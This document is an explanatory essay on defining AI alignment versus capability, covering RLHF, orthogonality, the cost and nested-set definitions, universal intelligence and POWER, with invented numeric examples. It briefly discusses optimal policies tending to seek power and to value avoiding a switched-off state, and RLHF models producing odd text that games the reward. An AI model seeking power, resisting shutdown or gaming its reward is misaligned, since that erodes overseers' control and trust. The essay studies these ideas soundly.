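# Alignment and Capability: How the Two Are Defined, and What the Definitions Mean for Dual-Use Research

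## What the distinction is and who relies on it

People who work on artificial intelligence often divide research into two kinds. Capability research makes systems better at achieving goals in general, such as writing a working program or diagnosing a disease correctly. Alignment research makes systems pursue the goals somebody intends for them. The distinction developed among researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, and it affects decisions about funding, publication and law.

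Suppose a foundation funds only alignment research, and a team asks it to fund a new training method that makes a language model follow instructions better. When asked for a three-sentence summary, the team's current model often writes five sentences. With the new method, it would write three. The grant rules require the foundation to classify the method as either alignment work or capability work, but it fits both descriptions. The method makes the model do what the user asked, which sounds like alignment. It also makes the model more useful for nearly every task, which sounds like capability, and companies would pay for it for that reason alone.

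Funders need the classification because a grant meant to make AI safer might also speed up development of the systems they worry about. Laboratories need it to divide staff and computing power between safety and other work, and to report that division to outsiders. Publishers, including researchers who post their own code, need it to decide which results to release in full. Treaty drafters need it because an agreement that halts capability research but exempts alignment research can work only as well as the test inspectors use to tell the two apart.

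Roughly, capability is how well a system can achieve a wide range of goals, and alignment is how far it pursues what its operator intends. The operator is the person or organisation whose intended goals the system ought to serve. An intervention is any change to a system that somebody wants to classify. It is usually a training method, but it can be a rule or an incentive, since the same question arises for companies and other groups of people. Classifying an intervention also requires a baseline. The foundation is comparing the current model with the model after the new training, and it could get a different answer if it started from a different model.

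### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers start with random weights, run the model over an enormous body of text, and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Predicting text well takes grammar, facts, some arithmetic and a sense of how arguments go, and the model acquires much of this in training. The result is a program that continues documents. Given the line "Write a polite reply to this complaint", it may produce another writing exercise instead of a reply, because many web pages list one exercise after another.

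Fine-tuning is further training on less material, chosen more selectively. In the simplest version, people write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to predict those answers just as it learned to predict web text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces the written answers with judgements. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that reproduces the choices. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The language model then answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's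 weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, so they maximise the average of r − β·log(p_new / p_old), where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and earlier models give to the answer and β sets how heavily drift counts. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange text that scores well but that people would not like.

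The reward r is a single number, which matters for the foundation's question. A rater may prefer one answer because it is correct and the other is wrong, or because it does what the request asked while the other competently answers a different question. The first looks like a difference in ability and the second like a difference in aim. The reward model combines both into one score, and training then adjusts all the weights to raise that score, with no step that separates the two.

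### Whose intention counts

The phrase "what the operator intends" doesn't specify who the operator is. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "aimability" to mean doing what the creator, developer, owner or user intends, and these can be four different parties. Suppose an airline licenses a model from a laboratory, and a traveller asks the airline's chatbot whether a rival flies the same route for less. The traveller wants a straight answer, the airline would rather the chatbot changed the subject, and the laboratory has its own rules about deceiving customers. Better instruction-following helps whichever party's instructions the model ranks first, so a claim that a method improves alignment is incomplete unless it names the operator.

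Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two alignment problems. The direct problem is whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals. The social problem covers its effects on everyone else, including people who are harmed and had no say. An app that keeps teenagers scrolling until two in the morning, as its owner planned, is directly aligned but not socially aligned. The team's training method addresses the direct problem, but whether it helps with the social one depends on who gives the instructions.

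In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, defined an AI A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", as quoted in Barnett (2024), *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*. His definition differs from Korinek and Balwit's by one verb, with "trying" in place of "accomplishes", so an assistant that tries to do what its operator wants but fails is aligned by his definition and not by theirs. This matters for the grant because the model that wrote five sentences may have been trying to write three and miscounted, or it may have written its usual sort of summary, ignoring the number requested. Only the second is a failure of alignment by Christiano's definition, and the foundation cannot tell which happened from the five sentences alone.

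According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, people invented the term "alignment" for the hard technical problem of existential safety, which concerns AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The problem is to make a system whose goals match yours so closely that you can hand matters over to it and trust it not to act against you. By that stricter standard, a method for getting summaries to the right length is far from alignment, and the applicants would have to describe how it could lead there. Under the first-pass meaning, any gain in pursuing what the operator intends is enough. A fair amount of disagreement over whether some piece of work "is alignment" probably comes from one person using the stricter meaning and the other the looser one.

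### Why two properties and not one

The distinction between ability and aim owes a lot to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A very able agent might therefore want to cure malaria or to make as many paperclips as possible, and we couldn't tell which from its ability alone.

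A chess program illustrates the claim. It searches through possible continuations, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best score. Searching twice as deep makes it better at whatever it is doing. If a programmer flips the sign of the score, the program will work just as skilfully towards losing. In this design the search and the score are separate pieces of code, so a programmer can change one without changing the other.

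Some moral realists reject the thesis. They hold that there are moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would find them, and that anyone who really grasped them would be moved to act on them. If so, enough capability would bring good aims (though not necessarily the operator's aims). Bostrom can reply that he uses "intelligence" in a thin sense, so that an agent could plan superbly and know every moral truth, yet lack the motive to act on any of them. A realist can answer that such an agent isn't fully rational, but its plans would be no less effective, and the people who fund alignment research fear effective plans towards bad ends.

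Even if the thesis is right, it gives the foundation less than it might seem to, because it is about which combinations of ability and aim could exist, not how to get from one to another. Latitude and longitude also vary independently, yet almost every road changes both. Unlike the chess program, a language model has no separate line of code for its goal. Whatever abilities and aims it has are in the same weights, and training changes them together. The "more or less" in Bostrom's formulation also matters, because a very simple system may have no room to represent a complicated goal and so cannot pursue one. A model must also understand an instruction before it can follow it, so some improvements in following instructions will simply be improvements in understanding them. The thesis makes it sensible to ask separately how able the team's model is and what it aims at, but it doesn't show that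 the team's method, or any other, changes only one of these.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

A critic of the grant who calls the method dual-use might mean either of two things. One is that the method serves both alignment and capability, because it makes the model obey better and also makes it better at many other kinds of work. A plainer name for this is capability spillover, meaning a gain in general capability that results from work done for alignment.

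The other complaint is that the method helps bad operators as well as good ones. This is close to the meaning of "dual-use" in export control, where the term describes goods with both civilian and military applications. The complaint applies to aimability by definition, since aimability covers whatever the operator intends, "whether or not that thing is good or bad". Training a model to follow instructions more exactly therefore also makes it more useful to a fraudster.

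Either complaint can be true without the other. Suppose the team tested its method and found that the model had become more obedient, but that its exam scores and its success rate at programming were unchanged. There would be no spillover into capability, but the fraudster would still have a better tool. Now suppose a different method trains a model to recognise and refuse fraudulent requests, and also happens to make it better at spotting contradictions in any text. This method does spill over into capability, but it makes the model less useful for fraud.

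Spillover and misuse also call for different remedies. The foundation could address spillover by asking for measurements of general ability before and after training. Those measurements would not help it assess misuse, which depends on who gets the model and what else constrains them. Using one word for both problems invites people to answer a complaint about one with evidence about the other, so "dual-use" is better kept for its export-control sense of research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

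### Alignment beyond AI

All of this applies beyond software. In *Alignment versus AI Alignment* (4 February 2022), Alex Flint examines which difficulties in aligning AI also appear with governments, markets, companies and a person's own habits. He begins by observing that some interventions on an intelligent system last and others fade. Changes to a bacterium's genome or a market's trade regulations persist because they reach the part of the system that governs its long-run behaviour. If someone adds one barrel of oil to the market, prices adjust until the barrel makes no difference. Flint defines alignment in general as successfully steering the future towards our true terminal values (the things we want for their own sake) by acting on that lasting part of an intelligent system.

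He gives three examples that fall outside the definition. Redirecting a stream to water crops has lasting effects, but a stream is not an intelligent system. A haircut acts on an intelligent system, a person, but doesn't change what produces that person's settled behaviour. Digging a well to get water is a task someone does directly, without working through an intelligent system.

None of the three exclusions rules out the team's method. It acts on a language model, which counts as an intelligent system for Flint's purposes, and it alters the weights, which shape every later conversation. A clever prompt that someone types once is more like the haircut. But the exclusions don't rule out pretraining either, at least when the people doing it have good ends in view, and most of a model's general ability comes from pretraining. One of Flint's own examples also involves a gain in ability. On his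 account, a breeder who selects dogs for hunting is aligning a population of animals with a goal through its gene pool, and the dogs' hunting ability rises from one generation to the next. For Flint, alignment means getting things done by shaping an intelligent system and then letting it work, which includes a lot of what other people would call capability.

In another respect, Flint's notion of alignment is stricter than the everyday one. It refers to our true values, whereas aimability covers any operator's intention. Training a model to serve a fraudster faithfully would count as a success in aimability but not as alignment in Flint's sense.

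Flint's examples share five ingredients: an intelligent system, a model of how that system works, a workable statement of the goal, a theory that connects interventions to the goal, and the practical know-how to carry them out. In machine learning, the statement of the goal is the training objective, and Flint concedes that the theory exists only in part. He thinks the theory matters because an intelligent system may push very hard on whatever framework people build around it, so a small error in stating the goal can grow into a large error in the result. The strange, high-scoring text that RLHF produces without its penalty is a modest example. The foundation could reasonably ask the team why it expects a higher reward score to keep indicating better obedience after the model has trained against that score for a long time. The answer would bear on whether the method works as alignment, though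 it would not settle whether the method is also capability work.

A reader raised that second question in the essay's comments, objecting that some of Flint's measures for aligning a company would make it more effective at almost any goal. In their exchange, the reader gave what this report calls the cost definition, in which capability lowers the average cost of reaching any goal, while alignment raises the relative cost of goals the operator does not want. Flint gave the nested-set definition, in which capability makes success at some goal more likely, while alignment makes success at the operator's goal more likely.

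## Defining both by the cost and likelihood of reaching goals

The commenter who gave the cost definition called it a heuristic and an attempt to describe an intuition. The definition averages cost over the system's possible goals using a "reasonable" prior, which here means a weight for each goal, with the weights adding up to 1. Many interventions both lower the average cost and raise the relative cost of unwanted goals, so the commenter described a spectrum, with a company's mission statement nearer the alignment end and quick iteration nearer the capability end. Neither the commenter nor Flint wrote formulas, so the ones below are a reconstruction. They show some choices that the verbal definitions leave open.

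Let c(g) be what it costs the system to achieve goal g, in hours or money or computing time, and let p(g) be the weight of that goal in the prior. An intervention changes the cost to c′(g). Then

capability gain = Σ p(g) · [c(g) − c′(g)]

where Σ means adding up over all goals. For alignment, divide the goals into those the operator wants and those the operator doesn't, and take the average cost within each group, C_wanted and C_unwanted. The alignment gain is the rise in C_unwanted relative to C_wanted.

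The capability formula fails in the common case where a model can't reach some goal at all. If it can't prove a certain theorem, its cost for that goal is infinite, and so is its average cost, however small the goal's weight. The average stays infinite after almost any improvement. Capping the cost fixes this, and is better than averaging only over goals the system can already reach, which leaves out the improvements people most want to know about, where a system does something for the first time. With a cap of 1,000 hours, a theorem that goes from impossible to 200 hours counts as a saving of 800 hours, though the size of the gain depends on the cap.

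### Relative cost

"Relative" could refer to a ratio or a difference, and the two give different results. Suppose a system takes 10 hours to reach a wanted goal and 20 to reach an unwanted one. A chip that is twice as fast cuts these times to 5 and 10 hours. The ratio stays at 2, so under the ratio reading the chip has no effect on alignment. The difference falls from 10 hours to 5, so under the difference reading the chip makes the system less aligned.

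Now suppose that, instead of installing the chip, an engineer removes a setup step that took five hours whatever the goal. The costs become 5 and 15 hours. The difference is still 10 hours, but the ratio has risen from 2 to 3, so by the ratio reading the engineer has done alignment work. Neither reading gets both cases right, because it's hard to believe that skipping a setup step makes a system more faithful to its operator, and about as hard to believe that a faster chip makes it less so.

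Whether to compare costs by their difference or their ratio depends on how costs affect what the system ends up doing. If every extra hour makes a goal 10% less likely, the odds of the wanted goal over the unwanted one depend on the difference. They start at about 2.9 to 1 and fall to 1.7 to 1 with the faster chip. If instead every doubling of the cost halves the likelihood, the odds depend on the ratio and stay at 2 to 1 with either chip. The cost definition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how likelihood depends on cost.

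A hard time limit is a simple link of this kind. A system limited to 12 hours could reach only the wanted goal before the chip arrived, but can reach both afterwards. An operator who relied on the unwanted goal taking too long has lost that protection, even though alignment, as measured by the ratio, has not fallen. Anyone who classifies work by relative cost alone would miss this loss.

### Three nested sets

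Flint's reply starts from likelihoods. He pictures all the outcomes that might follow from running a system. Within these lie the outcomes where it succeeds at some goal or other, and within those lie the outcomes where it succeeds at the operator's goal. Capability interventions concentrate probability on the larger of these two inner sets, and alignment interventions on the smaller. Weak unaligned systems didn't worry Flint much, and powerful aligned ones didn't worry him at all. His worry was about powerful systems that succeed at something else. (His confidence about powerful aligned systems depends on his essay's stricter notion of alignment, which excludes faithful service to a fraudster.)

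The foundation's grant can illustrate the definition, using invented numbers. The team gives its current model 1,000 requests for a three-sentence summary. The model produces 800 competent summaries, of which 200 have three sentences. If any competent summary counts as success at some goal, the chance of success at some goal is 0.8 and the chance of success at the operator's goal is 0.2. Suppose more pretraining then raises the 800 competent summaries to 960, but only a quarter still have three sentences, so the operator gets 240 instead of 200. The extra pretraining is an alignment intervention by Flint's wording because it has concentrated probability on the operator's goal, even though a competent summary is no more likely to have three sentences than before.

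Conditional probability removes this problem. Success at the operator's goal is always also success at some goal, so

P(operator's goal) = P(some goal) × P(operator's goal, given some goal)

The first factor on the right can stand for capability and the second for alignment. Pretraining in the example changes only the first. To compare a model before and after an intervention, divide each new probability by the old one and take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

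total gain = capability gain + alignment gain

In base 2 the gains come out in bits, and one bit means that a probability has doubled.

| Change to the model | Some goal | Operator's goal, given some goal | Operator's goal | Capability gain (bits) | Alignment gain (bits) | Total gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The team's method | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 1.58 | 1.72 |
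| More pretraining | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Discarding every answer of the wrong length | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

On these figures, alignment accounts for 92% of the gain from the team's method. The foundation could report both components, so it wouldn't have to choose one label for the method.

Flint thought his nested sets explained why there is a spectrum, and the decomposition shows how. Suppose a method turns 100 of the five-sentence summaries into three-sentence ones. The operator gets 300 good answers instead of 200, a gain of 0.58 bits, and all of it is alignment because the number of competent summaries hasn't changed. Another method turns 100 incompetent answers into competent three-sentence summaries. The operator again gets 300 good answers, but 0.17 bits of the gain are capability and 0.42 are alignment, because adding competent answers that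 are also what the operator wanted raises both factors. Most real training probably does a mixture of these things, so it usually falls somewhere between the ends of the spectrum.

Describing a change to a system takes two coordinates, alignment and capability, rather than a single spectrum. Discarding answers of the wrong length, for example, gains two bits of alignment and loses two of capability, so it has no sensible place on a line between them. The operator gets no more good summaries than before, but no longer gets unwanted ones. It also helps to track the number of successes at something other than the operator's goal. With more pretraining, these rise from 600 to 720 per 1,000 requests, even as the operator gets more of what was asked for. The rise hardly matters for summaries, but it corresponds to Flint's worry, and it can happen while every customer reports an improvement.

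The decomposition also has limits. If the current model never succeeds at the operator's goal, the total gain from the first success is infinite. The split between capability and alignment depends on what counts as success at "some goal". Suppose the foundation counted any grammatical text as success, and 990 of the 1,000 answers were grammatical both before and after the team's training. The capability gain would then be zero and the alignment gain would be the full 1.72 bits, even though the model and its answers are the same.

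### Narrower for one goal, wider across goals

Later in the exchange, Flint described capability in a way that sounds like the opposite of concentration. He suggested asking, for any outcome, whether we could give the system a goal that would make it steer towards that outcome. The range of such outcomes expands as the system becomes more powerful.

A thermostat shows why both descriptions can be right. It can be set to 18, 19, 20 or 21 degrees. With a poor heater, the room ends up anywhere between 15 and 24 degrees regardless of the setting. With a good one, it ends up within half a degree of the setting. The good heater allows far fewer outcomes for any single setting, but it also lets the household reliably choose any temperature on the dial, which the poor heater did not. A third heater, stuck at 20 degrees, also produces very concentrated outcomes, but it is useless to anyone who wants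 18. Concentrated outcomes are therefore evidence of capability only if the outcome changes when the goal does.

Information theory can express this in one formula. Write H for uncertainty measured in bits, so that four equally likely temperatures amount to 2 bits. Then

range of control = H(outcome) − H(outcome, given the goal)

The first term is large when the system can bring about many different outcomes, and the second is small when each goal reliably leads to its own outcome. If the household uses all four settings equally often, an accurate heater scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits and the stuck one scores 0 − 0 = 0. The poor heater also scores 0, because the setting makes no difference and the two terms are therefore equal.

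A heater with its dial wired backwards also scores 2 bits. It has as much range as the accurate heater, but it gives 21 degrees when the household asks for 18. Rewiring the dial would be almost purely alignment work, because it would fix the heater's aim completely without adding to its range.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's optimisation power, which he proposed in 2008, measures only the narrowing. It takes a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and asks what share of all possible outcomes are at least as good as the one that occurred:

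optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

If only one outcome in 1,024 ranks as high as the result, the score is 10 bits. The score depends on whose ranking is used. When the household asks the miswired heater for 18 degrees and gets 21, all four possible temperatures are at least as close to 18 as the result, so the heater scores 0 bits by the household's ranking. By the reverse ranking, only one temperature in four does as well, so it scores 2 bits. Optimisation power therefore measures service to the operator when it uses the operator's ranking, and skill when it uses the system's own. The score also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided, because dividing the good ones more finely than the bad makes them a larger share of the list.

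### The mapping from outcomes to goals

If every outcome counts as a goal, the system always achieves some goal. P(some goal) is then always 1, its logarithm is always 0, and no intervention can count as a capability gain. Even a faster chip that helps the operator would count purely as alignment work. The nested-set definition can therefore distinguish alignment from capability only if some outcomes don't count as goals.

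The commenter pointed out that anyone who treats goals and outcomes as different is already assuming a mapping from one to the other, and compared them to macrostates and microstates in thermodynamics. A microstate of a gas specifies every molecule, while a macrostate specifies properties like temperature and pressure, and a vast number of microstates share each macrostate. Similarly, an outcome is a complete description of the universe, while a goal describes only the features that the system can perceive. A thermostat can't distinguish two rooms at 20 degrees in which the air molecules have different positions, so both outcomes correspond to the same goal. A real system is part of the world it acts on, so many outcomes always share a goal. The set of goals would be the same as the set of outcomes only in the unrealistic limit of a system that could perceive every difference.

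This explains why goals are coarser than outcomes, but it doesn't answer the objection, because every microstate still belongs to some macrostate. A room at 15 degrees is in the 15-degree macrostate, so if every macrostate counts as a goal, the heater has succeeded again.

One solution is to restrict the list to certain macrostates. The foundation did this when it counted competent summaries and ignored other text. This is workable, but whoever writes the list strongly influences the verdict, as the case of grammatical text showed.

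Another option is to count success only at the goal the system is pursuing. Fifteen degrees is then a failure for a thermostat set to 20. But the foundation now has to know what the model is trying to do, which is the central question of intent alignment and may not be clear from outcomes alone. The sets also stop being nested, because the operator's goal can come about while the model fails at its own. For example, a model might set out to write five sentences, hit a length limit after the third, and so give the operator the right summary by accident. The product formula leaves this case out unless we add a term for lucky failures.

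Under Flint's idea of varying the goal, the tester assigns the goals and so doesn't need to know the system's current aim. But this assumes that the system adopts whatever goal it is given. A model that ignores its instructions will show very little range, even if it could do much more by following them, so this test of capability partly measures aimability.

Comparing a system before and after training is also difficult because its set of goals may change. The commenter expected a self-improving system to improve its own perception too, so that its goals became finer with every cycle. Something similar could happen with the team's model. If the current version can't distinguish three sentences from five, a three-sentence summary isn't a separate goal for it, and there is no earlier cost to compare with the new version's cost. The foundation can avoid this problem by writing its own list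 of goals before it tests either model. This would give up the commenter's idea that the goals are the system's own, but two models tested on different lists can't really be compared.

### How much each goal counts

Even when people agree on a list of goals, whether training counts as adding capability can depend on how they weight those goals. For example, training might cut the time needed for a programming task from four hours to one but raise the time needed for a good poem from two hours to three. With equal weights, the average time falls from 3 hours to 2, so the training adds capability. If programming has a weight of one tenth and poetry nine tenths, the average rises from 2.2 hours to 2.8, so the training reduces capability. The training adds capability only if programming has a weight above one quarter.

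An intervention that lowers the cost of reaching every goal on the list, as a faster chip would, adds capability whatever the weights. The weights matter for interventions that help with some goals and hurt others, which includes a good deal of fine-tuning. "Reasonable prior" could mean weighting goals by how often people ask for them or by how much harm they would do. If the weights reflect frequency, designing a biological weapon gets almost no weight and training that prevented it would hardly count as alignment, whereas weighting by harm would make the same training very important.

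Legg and Hutter made the most ambitious attempt to fix the weights once and for all, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). From a survey of definitions by psychologists and others they distilled an informal one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make it formal, they describe an agent that exchanges signals with an environment. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The environment's way of giving rewards defines the goal, so in a chess environment the reward might come for winning. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment μ, and Legg and Hutter consider only environments where the total can never exceed 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

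Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

added up over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so equal weights are impossible. Legg and Hutter weight each one by its simplicity. K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. They chose simplicity because they consider it part of intelligence to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, even though a more complicated rule that also fits would give 58.

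The formula gives sensible scores in some easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and does badly everywhere else. A simple program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher than Deep Blue because it can pick up basic regularities in almost any environment.

But the definition still depends on a prior, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine alters K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. This constant matters little when measuring the complexity of long strings, but it matters more for weights, where it is in an exponent. A constant of only 10 bits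 can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to choose the reference machine by some criterion, such as having the fewest states. It also notes that AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected future reward, gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. AIXI has a built-in prior, so its top score is guaranteed only if that prior matches the measure's.

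*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports a different complaint, that the universal distribution gives very high weight to the simplest problems. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a million times as much as one that takes 30. Legg and Hutter partially answer this by pointing out that a complex environment needn't be difficult. For example, it could have elaborate structure but give the full reward whatever the agent does. A simple environment can also be difficult, as in Go, which has short rules but is very hard to play well. Still, much of what people want from a language model, such as diagnosing patients or fixing a large program, takes a long description by any standard. A model could improve greatly at all of these tasks with hardly any change in its score.

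An agent's universal intelligence also depends partly on what it is trying to do. Legg and Hutter put a random agent at the bottom of the scale, apart from agents that actively try to do badly. An agent that skilfully avoided reward would score below random, like the chess program with its scoring reversed. By the nested-set definition, that program is very capable because it succeeds at a goal, even though the goal is the wrong one. A low score could therefore mean that an agent lacks ability or that it isn't trying to get the reward.

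Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this sort of definition theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter defend it by comparison with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passes them. Legg and Hutter would rather define the ideal and accept that every test of it is imperfect. This is a fair defence of the definition, but a foundation working to a deadline still needs a test it can use.

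Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat the weights differently. They start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their setting is a Markov decision process: a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. V*(s) is the most reward an agent could expect from state s onwards if it acted perfectly. Given a distribution D over reward functions, they define

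POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · average over D of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the reward for its current state. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent in a state it can never leave, such as being switched off, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in its choice for good has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With nine such states, its POWER is 9/10. Options are valuable when the goal isn't yet known, even though the agent will use only some of them for any one goal.

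Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution. If D contains only the goal of being switched off, the off state has the most POWER. They reply that some comparisons hold for most distributions. If the options at state B include a relabelled copy of the options at state A, plus at least one more, then swapping the labels turns any distribution that favours A into one that favours B. Counted this way, distributions that favour A can't outnumber the others, so B has at least as much POWER as A for most distributions. The argument requires only this structural relation between the two sets of options, not a "reasonable prior".

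This elegantly avoids the problem, but only when one set of options contains a copy of the other, so it doesn't cover the training that improved programming and damaged poetry. Swapping labels also treats goals as interchangeable, but an operator's goals aren't a random relabelling of anyone else's, and the operator may care a great deal about poems.

POWER also measures something different from universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter compare agents across a fixed set of environments. Turner and colleagues assume a perfect agent and compare the situations it might be in, although an appendix relaxes that assumption. Money raises POWER but training doesn't, because the formula already assumes the best possible behaviour. The cost definition covers both, since a goal becomes easier to reach whether the system gets more skill or more resources. The foundation's applicants are changing the model's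 weights but not its situation, so its POWER, in the basic form, would not change.

Neither measure includes an operator, so each at most resembles the capability half of the definition. One could build an alignment half from POWER by comparing the average over goals the operator wants with the average over goals the operator doesn't want. With an imperfect agent in place of the perfect one, this would be close to the commenter's definition, but with value instead of cost. The foundation would still have to choose the two sets of goals and their weights, but it could do so before seeing the team's results, then repeat the calculation with other weights to see whether the verdict changes.

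## Mission statements, incentives and fast iteration as test cases

The exchange between Flint and the commenter began with a disagreement about companies. Flint imagines founding a company to build a particular product, and worries that the company will lose focus, avoid risk or take too long to try things out. His remedies are a clear mission statement that the founder keeps repeating, promotions for people who take well-calibrated risks (risks that pay off about as often as they predicted), and quick iteration from the start, so that it becomes a habit. He counts all three as ways to align the company with the product.

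When the commenter objected that such measures would help with most missions, Flint defended incentives by arguing that good ones free a founder from keeping track of what everyone does. The founder can trust that the work will add up to the intended result, much as a government steers a market through taxes. But he accepted part of the objection. Aligning a system generally takes clarity, he wrote, and clarity generally makes the system more capable. He expected that in AI, too, an insight that let people build and align a very clear goal-pursuing system would also make such systems more powerful.

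The commenter then granted that a specific mission statement aligns an organisation with that mission, but still saw fast iteration as different. A founder could build a company that iterates quickly and fail to get it to adopt the mission, in which case the company would be capable but not aligned.

### Numbers for one company

Suppose the founder wants to build an appointment system that patients of rural clinics can use by text message. The company can succeed at only one product, which might be that system or something else, such as hospital billing software or a fitness app. At the start, it has a 0.20 chance of succeeding at any product and a 0.05 chance of succeeding at the founder's, so the founder's product accounts for a quarter of its chance of success. These probabilities and those in the table are invented. The gains are calculated from them using the decomposition of the nested-set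 definition, with the founder as operator.

| Measure | Some goal | Founder's goal | Founder's share of successes | Capability gain (bits) | Alignment gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.05 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Fast iteration | 0.40 | 0.10 | 25% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Promotions for any well-judged risk | 0.30 | 0.075 | 25% | 0.58 | 0 |
| Promotions for well-judged risks on the founder's product | 0.24 | 0.12 | 50% | 0.26 | 1.00 |
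| Specific mission statement | 0.25 | 0.15 | 60% | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| Vague mission statement | 0.30 | 0.09 | 30% | 0.58 | 0.26 |

Fast iteration doubles the chance of success for both the founder's product and the fitness app. The founder is better off, but the company is no more likely than before to choose the founder's product over another. It therefore fits the commenter's description of a company that is capable but unaligned.

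The specific statement might be "Build appointment software for rural clinics". It mostly moves effort away from other products, which counts as alignment. It also brings a small capability gain, because people who know what they are building waste less time, and this is the clarity Flint mentioned. A vague statement, such as "Improve healthcare through technology", may cheer staff up and help them cooperate, but it doesn't rule out billing software or the fitness app. On these numbers, the vague statement is mostly a capability measure.

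"Incentives" is too broad a category to classify as either alignment or capability, because the effect of a promotion system depends on what it rewards. If managers promote anyone whose gambles turn out about as well as predicted, the company gets better at gambling on whatever its staff like. Counting only gambles on the founder's product would also steer the company toward that product. Flint's defence of incentives fits the second version better, since the founder can stop watching everyone only if the incentives reward what the founder wants.

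### Which goals count

The commenter added that even a specific mission statement helps with every goal it could plausibly describe, and most real statements could describe more than one. "Build appointment software for rural clinics" fits the founder's text-message system, but it also fits a booking website or a program for receptionists who take calls. One could therefore say that the statement raises the company's capability to achieve any of these.

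The result changes if the reference class, the set of outcomes that count as goals, includes only the readings of the specific statement and leaves out the billing software and the fitness app. Suppose the statement raises the chance of success at one of these readings from 0.08 to 0.24. The founder's own chance rises from 0.05 to 0.15, as before. Both triple, so the founder's share of successes stays at 62.5%. The statement now adds 1.58 bits of capability and no alignment.

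Both calculations describe the same company and staff, and in both the chance of success at something other than clinic software falls from 0.12 to 0.01. With the broad reference class, this fall counts as alignment, because the company has exchanged successes the founder didn't want for ones the founder wanted. With the narrow class, a fitness app never counted as a success, so the company seems to have gone from failing to succeeding.

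Broadening the class of goals further shifts the result the other way, toward alignment. Suppose that staying in business for five years also counts as a goal, that every company with a successful product achieves it, and that the chance of achieving it is 0.60 with or without the mission statement. The chance of achieving at least one goal is then 0.60 either way, so all 1.58 bits count as alignment.

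| What counts as a goal | Some goal, before and after | Capability gain (bits) | Alignment gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in business, or any product | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Any product | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| Any reading of the specific statement | 0.08 → 0.24 | 1.58 | 0 |

The total is the same in every row because it depends only on the founder's own chance of success. Only the split between alignment and capability changes. A claim that a mission statement is 80% alignment is therefore incomplete unless it lists the goals, and two people who agree on every fact about a company can still disagree about the percentage.

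Both of the last two classes have legitimate uses. An investor choosing among start-ups may well consider all the products each one might end up selling. A group of clinics that has already decided to buy appointment software has no interest in fitness apps and will ask only whether the company can deliver some version of that software.

The likelihood of the goals in the class matters more than their number, so a long list can look impartial even though a few goals decide the result. Adding a hundred products that the company has practically no chance of building changes nothing in the table, but adding the single goal of staying in business changes the verdict. Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights have a similar effect. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few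 that take 100 bits or fewer.

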